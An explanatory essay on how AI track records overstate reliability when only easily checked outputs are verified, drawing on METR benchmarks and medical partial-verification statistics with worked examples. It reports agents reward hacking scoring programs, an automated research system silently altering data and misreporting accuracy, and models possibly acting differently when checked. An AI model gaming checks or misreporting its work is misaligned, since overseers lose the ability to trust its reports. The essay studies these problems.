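# Verification bias in AI track records: what checked successes say about outputs nobody could check

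## What does an AI system's track record leave out?

People who rely on an AI system usually point to its track record, meaning the outputs that somebody checked and the verdict on each. That record helps predict the quality of unchecked outputs only to the extent that they resemble the checked ones. They may not, because people often check the outputs that are easiest to check. If the outputs that are hardest to check are also the ones most often wrong, the record overstates the system's reliability, and checking more outputs of the same kind will not correct the overstatement. Medical statisticians encountered a similar problem decades ago, in studies where only some of the patients who took a diagnostic test also received the definitive examination.

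An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself in many steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, scores software-writing agents on a suite of 228 tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes these as self-contained tasks with success criteria that a program can evaluate. By January 2026, the newest models failed relatively few of them, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Suppose a laboratory asks one of these agents which of two research programmes to fund for the next five years, and the agent recommends one as fluently as it writes code. No program can score the recommendation, and senior scientists may disagree about it. Waiting for the results will not settle the question either, because the laboratory will never see how the other programme would have turned out. The agent has a couple of hundred confirmed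 successes, but none of them is a recommendation of this kind.

An output is checkable if some available person or procedure can establish whether it is correct without taking too much time or money. The reference standard is the procedure that people treat as settling the truth, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumour, an expert review for a legal memorandum, a formal proof check for a theorem, or METR's scoring program for a task in its suite. Checkability depends on who is available and how much time and money they have. A proof that only one specialist understands is checkable if she has time to check it, and a forecast for 2031 becomes checkable in 2031.

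An output enters the record only after several steps, and outputs drop out at each one. Somebody chooses the task, the system produces an output, somebody reports it, a person or a program checks it, and the check ends in a verdict of right or wrong.

### Tasks that nobody sets

Much of what a track record leaves out is excluded before any output exists. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so its builders need tasks they can score. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives the rules that Bercovich and other contributors to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, developed after reviewing hundreds of proposals. Every task must be checkable by a program that is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. Bercovich also writes, "Reject tasks where grading is subjective", and gives the example of a request to make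 a game more fun.

Other rules in the guide narrow the set further. Two experts who read a task should write scoring programs that agree about which solutions pass, which excludes any assignment where half the work is deciding what the client wants. The author must also supply a solution or a convincing argument that one exists, so the benchmark will contain few problems that none of its potential authors could solve. Bercovich has good reasons for these rules, since an unreliable grader adds its own errors to the model's, and some tasks took well over forty hours of work even with a clear answer at the end. Still, a model's score doesn't reflect the tasks that reviewers rejected.

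The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of selection in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939) with a story about a fishing net. A man who studies sea life casts a net with a two-inch mesh, looks through his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Every haul confirms his conclusion, because smaller creatures pass through the mesh. When an onlooker objects that the sea is full of smaller creatures, the man replies that anything his net cannot catch lies outside his science. Eddington had some sympathy with that reply, since he was concerned with what physics can claim to know. But somebody who has to act on an AI system's answers cannot dismiss the ones that the scoring rule leaves out, because people use those answers too.

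The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point about AI forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that test sets with mechanical scoring create "a sort of selection bias" towards cut-and-dried tasks, and that companies' data on their own use of AI show messier work and weaker results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human intervention, and 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about a year earlier, a 50% chance of completing 320-minute tasks. Besides the choice of tasks, the two measurements also differ because the models come from different companies, and finishing real work without help may be a stricter test than satisfying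 a scoring program. But newer agents doing worse on shorter tasks is what we would expect if test sets select for tasks that can be graded mechanically.

METR says much the same about its own suite. Its page notes that most jobs involve other people and measures of success that no algorithm can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. METR added that the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

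Benchmark builders also select tasks that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions, kept only questions that the best models of the day had failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, warns that this kind of selection biases comparisons between models and people. Filtering against models removes questions that they already routinely answer correctly, but it does not cancel the preference for gradable tasks, because it still leaves out questions on which nobody could tell success from failure.

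In November 2026, METR updated its task suite to capture more of what it had missed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, lists much longer tasks among the additions, along with open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. The researchers' opinion of the evaluation designs is a weaker reference standard than a scoring program, though it is hard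 to see what else could serve.

Newsroom America also gives a reason why models might be more skilled at tasks whose outputs can be checked. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best where a computer can confirm that success at once. A computer can't do this for the choice of a research direction. If that account is right, models improve fastest on the outputs that are easiest to include in a track record.

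### Few long tasks, and fewer measured ones

The record also contains fewer results for longer tasks. METR's headline figure, the time horizon, is the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a task takes a human expert, then fits a curve of each model's success against that time and finds where it crosses 50%. A long task therefore needs a human time as well as a scoring program, and getting that time means paying a specialist to work on the task for a day or more.

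For its January 2026 release, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 in the older suite, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16%. The times for the other long tasks are estimates. A program can still check whether an agent solved those tasks, but METR has no firm measure of how hard they were. This uncertainty is reflected in its estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an interval from 170 to 729.

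Most of the tasks behind the original time horizon calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models came to pass nearly all the tasks, the analyst's choices had more effect on the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports, for example, that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

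The human times in the comparison are also filtered, because METR averages only successful attempts, and some tasks had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the failed human attempts. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, so in this case the omission had made the models look worse than they were. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variant. The reanalysis is one person's work, and AI wrote practically all of the code. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend.

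### What the system produces and what it reports

A track record leaves out answers that a model could have produced only with more time or text than the evaluation allowed. METR runs each task six times with limits on time and on how much text the model may generate, and its staff check afterwards whether those limits were large enough. METR also does not evaluate every model. On its page, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, and told readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

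Reporting removes further results from the record. This can be observed under controlled conditions in automated research systems, which run experiments and write papers about them without human help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification problem that no model could have met in training. Each system has an internal scoring function that picks which experiment to carry forward and report. The researchers gave this function five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they reversed the scores on the test data and left the training and validation scores alone. Good practice reserves test data for one final measurement, so a sound procedure would have kept choosing the same experiment. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never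 picked the experiment originally ranked last in 200 trials. Afterward, it picked that experiment 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

The same systems sometimes changed the data without mentioning it. Luo and colleagues had deliberately corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so the best honest accuracy was about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs. Its code showed that it had used only part of the data, or data it had generated itself, and the finished paper did not always disclose this. It also chose benchmarks from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when its instructions included the best previous scores on each benchmark, compared with 18.0% when they did not.

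Readers of the papers would have had little chance of noticing the omitted failures. An AI auditor that saw only the paper correctly judged whether a project contained one of four faults in 51.4% of cases, which is close to guessing. With the logs and code it reached 74.0%, although it still raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults and studied two systems in one field, so the percentages may not carry over to newer systems. The improvement is more useful than the exact percentages, because it means that keeping the logs and code preserves evidence of failures the paper omits.

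A track record can leave out evidence for reasons unrelated to failure. In METR's review of Anthropic, the company had the right to remove non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up its competitors. Whatever the motive, readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

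### Unreported failures, false acceptances and missing checks

Even METR checks some runs more closely than others. A program scores each run, but an agent can sometimes get the score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. METR therefore searches the runs for reward hacking, partly with language models and keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs. Unflagged runs keep their scores without that review. Scoring can also pass a failed run or fail a correct one. For its January release, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to hack or the scoring contained errors. Bercovich warns of scoring programs that task authors write by working backwards from their own solution, and that then reject other correct solutions.

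Three easily confused faults can therefore distort a record. An unreported failure is an output that someone knows or a log shows to be wrong, but that the published account omits. A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes the check and is recorded as a success. For example, TechRadar notes that OpenAI's agents hand in apparently finished assignments that need substantial correction. A missing check leaves an output with no verdict, as with some of the hundreds of AI-written mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October 2026.

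Fuller disclosure addresses unreported failures, and a stricter check reduces false acceptances, but neither helps when no check exists. The laboratory that asked for advice on its two research programmes could read every log and have a flawless grader for software, and it still wouldn't know whether the recommendation was right.

The effect of missing checks is also harder to estimate, because it can go either way. Leaving out failures or counting errors as successes makes a system look better than it is. Leaving out unchecked outputs does so only if they are wrong more often than the checked ones. Otherwise the record is small but not inflated. The way developers train models and the poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that unchecked outputs often do have a higher error rate, but that evidence comes from hard outputs that people eventually managed to assess. Being hard to check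 is also different from being hard to get right. A three-hundred-page derivation may consist of routine steps that a system handles well but no mathematician has time to read, while a one-line recommendation about which research programme to fund may be little better than a guess.

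## How does partial checking distort the measured accuracy of a medical test?

Researchers measure the accuracy of a medical test by giving it to patients and comparing each result with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A study can compute both directly only if every patient's true condition is known, but many patients with a normal result never get the reference standard. Leaving those patients out and computing accuracy from the rest causes partial verification bias.

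### Why a normal result seldom leads to a biopsy

Doctors usually have good reasons for not examining these patients further, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several. When a PET scan for cancer that has spread from the oesophagus shows a hotspot, a doctor can take tissue from it, but a clear scan doesn't show where to put the needle. Other examinations can be too dangerous. Angiography, in which a doctor injects dye through a catheter and X-rays the blood vessels, is still the best way to find a clot in the lung. But it can cause serious complications, so doctors now consider it unethical for patients whose symptoms and blood test make a clot unlikely. Sometimes the reason is unknown. In one study of 1,000 men, 145 met the criterion for a prostate biopsy, but 54 of them never had one.

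Doctors can check abnormal results far more often than normal ones. *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging*, a conference abstract on tests for coronary artery disease, pooled ten studies of 16,799 patients. Doctors sent 30.2% of patients with an abnormal exercise test for cardiac catheterisation, but only 2.3% of those with a normal one.

Physicians began writing about the consequences in the 1970s. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that studies should include a broad range of patients, both with and without the disease, and that researchers should interpret the test and establish the diagnosis independently of each other. They thought these precautions might have prevented the early optimism, and later disappointment, about carcinoembryonic antigen (a blood marker for cancer) and nitro-blue tetrazolium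 (a test for bacterial infection). Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) traces the term "work-up bias" to their paper.

In 1983 Rozanski, Diamond and Berman attributed a decline in the specificity of a heart scan to two causes. Newer patients had a higher probability of coronary disease before testing (38% against 7%), and doctors were increasingly using the scan to decide who should have angiography. Healthy people with a normal scan were therefore less likely to reach angiography and be counted. In a letter to the journal, *Specificity of Exercise Radionuclide Ventriculography*, Horton, Gordon and colleagues objected that the data could not support any claim about declining specificity. If a normal scan discourages angiography, as one would hope, nobody knows how many true negatives there were.

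Also in 1983, Begg and Greenes published a way to estimate that unknown number. Their paper in the journal *Biometrics* introduced the term "verification bias", and researchers still use their correction.

### The correction, step by step

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical programme that screens 500 people with an imaging test. Doctors strongly recommend a biopsy to the 100 people with abnormal findings, and 75 agree. Of the 400 people with normal findings, 40 have a biopsy anyway.

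| Imaging result | Biopsy found disease | Biopsy found no disease | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

The naive calculation uses only the 115 people who had a biopsy. Of the 55 with disease, 50 had an abnormal image, so sensitivity appears to be 91%. Of the 60 without disease, 35 had a normal image, so specificity appears to be 58%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal images had a biopsy, and only a tenth of those with normal images did. The calculation therefore leaves out most of the cancers the test missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared.

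Begg and Greenes started from Bayes' rule, which lets us calculate the probability of an abnormal result given disease from the probability of disease given each result. Write D for disease, + for an abnormal result and − for a normal one:

sensitivity = P(D | +) × P(+) ÷ [P(D | +) × P(+) + P(D | −) × P(−)]

The numerator is the share of all 500 people who have the disease and an abnormal image. The denominator adds the people who have the disease and a normal image, so it covers everyone with the disease. Each term can be estimated from the table:

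1. All 500 people had the imaging test, so P(+) is 100/500, or 0.2, and P(−) is 0.8.
2. Among people with abnormal images who had a biopsy, 50 of 75 had the disease, so P(D | +) is about 0.667.
3. Among people with normal images who had a biopsy, 5 of 40 had the disease, so P(D | −) is 0.125.
4. The numerator is 0.667 × 0.2, or 0.133. The people with disease and a normal image add 0.125 × 0.8, or 0.1. Sensitivity is 0.133 ÷ 0.233, or 57%.

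The method estimates 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal images and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the test caught 67 of 117 cancers. It also estimates that 350 healthy people had normal images and 33 had abnormal ones, so specificity is 350/383, or 91%. By these corrected estimates, the test misses more than four cancers in ten and seldom flags a healthy person, whereas the naive figures suggested that it rarely misses cancer but often raises false alarms.

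In steps 2 and 3, Begg and Greenes assume that, among people with the same imaging result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have the disease as those who did not. Statisticians call this kind of condition missing at random. It could easily be false here. Suppose the 40 people with normal images who had a biopsy asked for it because they had symptoms. Disease would then be rarer among the other 360 than the 12.5% found by biopsy. If the true rate among them were 5%, the test would have missed about 23 cancers instead of 50, and its sensitivity would be about 74%. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test the assumption with the data they have, because nobody recorded whether the people without a biopsy had the disease.

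When the assumption holds, the correction works well on average. Alonzo describes an imaginary study of 1,000 people in which the test's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90%. Everyone who tests positive gets the reference standard, but only a tenth of those who test negative do. Calculated from only the people who got the reference standard, sensitivity is 98% and specificity is 47%. Applying the formula to the same data gives exactly 80% and 90%.

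Correction can change results from real data just as much. Alonzo reports on 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Only 78 of them then had angiography. Sensitivity was 74% among those 78 patients and 24% after correction, while specificity rose from 65% to 94%. In the conference abstract on exercise tests, correction similarly lowered the pooled sensitivity of echocardiography from 85% to 33% and raised its specificity from 77% to 99%. So a normal result rules out heart disease much less reliably than doctors would conclude from the uncorrected figures.

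The corrected figure still depends on the assumption behind the correction. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses data on 2,688 people who had another kind of heart scan, of whom 471 had angiography. Sensitivity is 97.5% without correction, 82% with the Begg-Greenes method, and 71% with a method that allows the disease itself to affect who gets angiography.

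Partial checking can also make a test look less sensitive than it is. *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses* (de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2012) pooled 17 studies of a laboratory stain for a breast-cancer marker. Laboratories often sent samples with ambiguous stains for the more expensive reference test. Analyses that counted these samples as negative and ignored the bias underestimated the stain's sensitivity, probably because the laboratories had checked so many of them.

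### When few missed cases turn up

The correction has a second weakness, which remains even if its assumption is true. In the screening example, each person with a normal image who had a biopsy represents ten people with normal images. One more missed cancer among the 40 biopsies therefore adds ten to the estimated total. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the sensitivity for different numbers of missed cancers and changed nothing else:

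| Missed cancers found in 40 biopsies | Implied number among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

One patient out of 500 can change the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. If the biopsies find no missed cancers, the corrected sensitivity is 100%, even though 360 people with normal images have had no biopsy. Chance could produce differences of this size. With 5 cancers in 40 biopsies, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 4% to 27%.

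Cronin and Vickers simulated a larger study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had a disease, to see how much this matters. Each person had a test score, which tended to be higher in people with the disease. Researchers often summarise such a test by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A useless test has an area of 0.5 and a perfect one has an area of 1. The area was 0.750 in the full simulated data.

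They then hid the true condition of about 90% of the people. The chance of being checked depended only on the score, rising from 0.6% in the lowest tenth to 34% in the highest, so the assumption behind the correction was true by design. They repeated this selection five times on the same 5,000 people, and the corrected area was 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790. Of the 2,500 people with scores below the median, 99 had the disease, but each selection included only 40 to 65 of the 2,500, and between zero and four of those checked had the disease.

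Over 2,000 repetitions of the procedure, the average corrected area was 0.758, so the correction removed almost all of the bias. But 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860, compared with 0.728 and 0.774 when everyone was checked. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the study of 5,000 was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100. The 95% confidence intervals, which would normally warn readers of this imprecision, were also unreliable and contained the true value only 77% of the time.

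Checking more people helps only if the additional checks reach people whose cases the test missed. In one variation, Cronin and Vickers checked 60% of the people but almost nobody with a low score, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.552 and 0.819. In another, they checked only 10%, spread fairly evenly over the scores, and the range narrowed to between 0.677 and 0.820. Checking fewer people gave the better estimate because more of the checks found missed cases.

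Published studies have had the same problem. In 2004 Dannecker and colleagues reported on a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer, in 435 women, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. They found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, in 2002 Miller and colleagues reported on a heart scan in 14,273 people, of whom 1,853 had angiography, and found 32 missed cases. The corrected sensitivity was 65%. It would have been 68% with 25 missed cases and 62% with 40, so the estimate was fairly stable.

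Punglia and colleagues corrected the measured accuracy of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test for prostate cancer and reported an area under the curve of 0.86 for men under 60. Their data apparently contained no cancers among younger men with a PSA below 0.9, a group that Cronin and Vickers estimate at about 2,300 men. One cancer in that group would have lowered the area to 0.78. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the group probably contained well over 100 undetected cancers, based on another trial that biopsied men whatever their PSA.

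They conclude that no correction is likely to overcome a count of zero. They suggest designing the study so that a random sample of people with normal results gets the reference standard, although some healthy people will then have an unpleasant procedure they did not need.

### Different standards and different patients

A study can avoid leaving people out by using an easier method to check those who would otherwise go unchecked. This causes a different error, differential verification bias, if the two methods can disagree about the same patient and the test result affects which method a patient gets.

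Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain this distortion with appendicitis. Suppose a child has a mild case that would clear up without treatment. If the child has pain in the lower right abdomen, a surgeon operates and finds an inflamed appendix, so the pain counts as a true positive. If the same child has no pain there, doctors wait, the inflammation goes away, and the absence of pain counts as a true negative. Because either result is counted as correct, such cases make both sensitivity and specificity come out too high.

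Kohn and colleagues also discuss a study of a simple test for a broken elbow, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. Of 958 adults, 647 could not do so, and all of them had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, which showed two fractures. The other 253 had only a follow-up for later problems, which identified three more fractures. If fractures were as common among all 311 as among the 58 who had an X-ray, the test would have missed about 11 fractures instead of 5. de Groot and colleagues reanalysed the same study using X-rays as the only reference standard. They found that the probability of no fracture after a normal test fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

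Spectrum bias arises when a study's participants differ from the people who will later take the test, and it can mislead even if every participant gets the same reference standard. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor reading two reports on a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If a tenth of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report and 50% according to the second. The test looks more accurate in the clinic study because its participants were either clearly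 infected or clearly not, and most errors occur in borderline cases.

The two problems can occur together, as they did in the 1983 dispute over the heart scan, but they need different remedies. A study with both problems has to recruit the right patients and also check those with normal results, because fixing one problem does not fix the other.

### What carries over to an AI system

Some AI systems are themselves diagnostic tests. Suppose a model reads a company's software and flags files as containing security flaws. Engineers investigate the flagged files but few of the others. If they calculate the model's sensitivity from only the files they investigated, they will overstate it for the same reason the screening programme did. The Begg-Greenes correction applies here unchanged.

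Most AI track records, such as those of models that write proofs or legal memoranda, give the share of checked answers that were right. The closest medical equivalent is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive test who have the disease. The equivalent of sensitivity would be something the record does not contain, such as the share of all provable statements in some area that the model proved.

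In Alonzo's imaginary study, the positive predictive value is 47% whether researchers check everyone or only the selected patients. Incomplete checking distorts sensitivity because it changes the balance between positive and negative results, but the predictive value is calculated only from the positives. De Groot and colleagues explain that the predictive value can also be biased if doctors decide whom to check using other information about the patient as well as the test result.

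In the screening example, 25 of the 100 people with abnormal images had no biopsy, and the correction assumed that two thirds of them had cancer, as among those who had one. Suppose instead that these 25 people had only faint shadows on their images and that 5 of them had cancer. The true predictive value would then be 55%, not 67%. People usually choose which AI outputs to check by the length of the answer, its subject and whether a program can score it. Any of these may be related to whether the answer is right, so medicine's reassuring result fails for AI track records.

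The quality of the reference standard matters in both fields. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whooping cough in which the traditional standard, bacterial culture, detected only 8 of 27 real cases. A newer test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%, but this appeared to be 62.5% when researchers judged the test against the culture, because the two tests tended to miss the same patients. Reviewers of AI outputs can also miss many errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) accounts for such misses by treating the human reviewer as another diagnostic test, with its own sensitivity and false-positive rate. If researchers can estimate those two rates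 independently, they can use the share of answers the reviewer accepted to calculate the share that were right.

A more serious difference is that doctors could obtain most of medicine's missing results. They could in principle biopsy every man in a screening programme, and the trial that estimated the hidden prostate cancers came close to doing so. Cost, risk and ethics are obstacles, but the procedure exists. For some AI outputs, such as the advice on which research programme to fund, no such procedure exists. These outputs therefore violate the condition statisticians call overlap, which is that every case has some chance of being checked. The Begg-Greenes method can't correct for them because it needs at least a few checked cases of each kind to scale up.

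A PSA blood test also gives the same result whether or not the doctor plans a biopsy to check it. People who interpret a test can be influenced by what they know, which is why Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted the diagnosis established independently, but blinding those people solves that problem. An AI system, however, may produce different work when it is being scored. The agents that METR caught obtaining a score without doing the task were exploiting the scoring program, and there is no scoring program to exploit when nobody checks. Training that rewards answers for passing a check may also teach a model to satisfy the checker in particular. In medicine, checking a random sample of people with normal results gives a sound estimate of how many cases the test missed. Checking a random sample of an AI system's outputs would give the same assurance only if the system could not tell which outputs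 would be checked.

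## How far can a record mislead when the hardest outputs go unchecked?

In an invented example, a company uses an AI system to answer 1,000 technical questions, and its engineers sort the answers by difficulty. They check most of the easy answers and a third of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, because nobody at the company can tell whether a hard answer is right.

| Difficulty | Answers | Checked | Right among checked | Accuracy of checked answers |
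|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Medium | 300 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 0 | – | unknown |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 580 | 96.7% |

The track record contains 600 answers, of which 580 are right, so the company reports an accuracy of 96.7%.

### The size of the overstatement

Let v be the share of outputs that people checked, A1 the accuracy of the checked outputs and A0 the accuracy of the rest. The overall accuracy A is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

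A = v × A1 + (1 − v) × A0

In the example v is 0.6 and A1 is 0.967, and nobody knows A0. Subtracting A from A1 gives the amount by which the record overstates the system's accuracy:

A1 − A = (1 − v) × (A1 − A0)

The overstatement is therefore the unchecked share multiplied by the gap in accuracy between checked and unchecked outputs. If the 400 unchecked answers were right 82% of the time, the gap would be 14.7 points and the overstatement would be 0.4 × 14.7, or 5.9 points. Overall accuracy would then be 90.8%. If the unchecked answers were more accurate than the checked ones, the gap would be negative and the record would understate the system's accuracy.

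The formula does not include the number of outputs, so a company that checked six million of ten million answers in the same pattern would overstate its accuracy by just as much. More checking can raise the reported figure. Suppose the engineers check the remaining 100 easy answers and find 98 of them right. The reported accuracy would rise to 96.9% (678 of 700), although the system's answers have not changed.

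### What the data show without any assumption

A0 is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the first formula gives the worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest overall accuracy that fit the data:

v × A1 ≤ A ≤ v × A1 + (1 − v)

The bounds on the company's accuracy are 58%, if all 400 unchecked answers are wrong, and 98%, if they are all right. Economists usually credit this approach to Charles Manski, who began publishing on it in 1989. They call the accuracy "partially identified" because the data only narrow it to a range, and would call it "point identified" if the data fixed a single value.

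The distance between the bounds is always the unchecked share, 1 − v, which is 40 points here. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so another million answers checked in the same proportions would leave the bounds 40 points apart.

The reported 96.7% lies inside the bounds, as the reported accuracy does for every record. The upper bound exceeds A1 by (1 − v) × (1 − A1), which is never negative. The checked answers alone therefore cannot refute the headline figure, and showing that it is too high requires an assumption about the unchecked answers.

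### Reweighting by difficulty

Here we can estimate accuracy with the modest assumption that, within each difficulty class, the unchecked answers are as accurate as the checked ones. Then 98% of the 600 easy answers (588) and 90% of the 300 medium answers (270) are right, for a total of 858 out of 900, or 95.3%.

Statisticians call this calculation inverse probability weighting. It weights each checked answer by the number of answers it represents, which is 600/500, or 1.2, for an easy answer and 300/100, or 3, for a medium one. In the raw record every checked answer counts once, so easy answers make up 83% of the record, although they are only two thirds of all easy and medium answers.

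Accuracy on the 100 hard answers could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so they could add between 0 and 100 right answers to the 858. Overall accuracy therefore lies between 85.8% and 95.8%, and the reported 96.7% is too high even if every hard answer is right.

These figures are also calculated as if the accuracy rates of the checked answers were exact. One more mistake among the 100 checked medium answers would lower the estimated number of correct answers by three, and overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The range from 85.8% to 95.8% reflects only the uncertainty about unchecked answers, and chance adds more at both ends.

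### Why the checked answers cannot test the assumption

The reweighting makes the same missing-at-random assumption as the Begg-Greenes correction, with difficulty in place of the imaging result. The engineers can check easy answers far more often than medium ones without violating this assumption, because the weights correct for that. The assumption fails, and the data are missing not at random, if their choice of which medium answers to check is related to whether those answers are right. This could happen if the engineers put off the medium answers with the most convoluted reasoning, and those answers were wrong more often.

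The table compares two situations in which the engineers would have exactly the same records.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 100 checked medium answers | 90 | 90 |
| Right among the 200 unchecked medium answers | 180 | 120 |
| True accuracy on medium answers | 90% | 70% |
| True accuracy on easy and medium answers | 95.3% | 88.7% |

The situations differ only in their unchecked answers, so the company cannot determine from its records which one it is in. The same problem arose with the patients who had no biopsy. In the second situation, overall accuracy is between 79.8% and 89.8%, so even the corrected range of 85.8% to 95.8% is too optimistic.

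Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use real ratings to show how unrepresentative sampling distorts AI evaluation. They used PRISM, a set of conversations with language models in which users rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 100, so the true averages were known. They then drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analysed them as if every response had been equally likely to appear. The error in the average persisted as they added more ratings, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A larger sample drawn this way has the same excess of rejected responses, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

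A very weak link between checking and quality can do this. The overstatement formula has an equivalent form, in which r is the correlation between being checked and the output's score, and s is the standard deviation of the scores:

A1 − A = r × s × √((1 − v) ÷ v)

When Kawano and colleagues rated 5% of the responses, the correlation between whether a response was rated and its score was only 0.029 in absolute value. Multiplying that by the square root of the ratio of unrated to rated responses, about 4.4, shows that the average is off by about an eighth of a standard deviation. They note that this matches the bias of a typical online survey panel of volunteers.

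In this experiment, the selection made the models look worse than they were. Something similar may happen with deployed systems, because complaints or flags often determine which conversations human graders see. In the company example, the engineers check what is convenient, which would probably make the system look better than it is. Both effects could occur in the same company, and the record wouldn't show which was larger.

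Recording more about each answer makes the assumption more plausible. If the engineers also noted each answer's length and subject, they could compare unchecked answers with more similar checked ones. But an engineer who skips an answer because something about it seems odd is using information that the spreadsheet lacks.

### Why reweighting cannot reach the hard answers

Even if the missing-at-random assumption holds, reweighting gives no estimate for the hard answers because none of them were checked (a lack of overlap). The weight for a class is the number of answers in it divided by the number checked, which for the hard class is 100 divided by zero.

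The two conditions can fail separately. In the second column of the table, the engineers check a third of the medium answers, so there is overlap, but the checked answers are unrepresentative. The engineers check none of the hard answers, so overlap fails there even though they don't select on quality.

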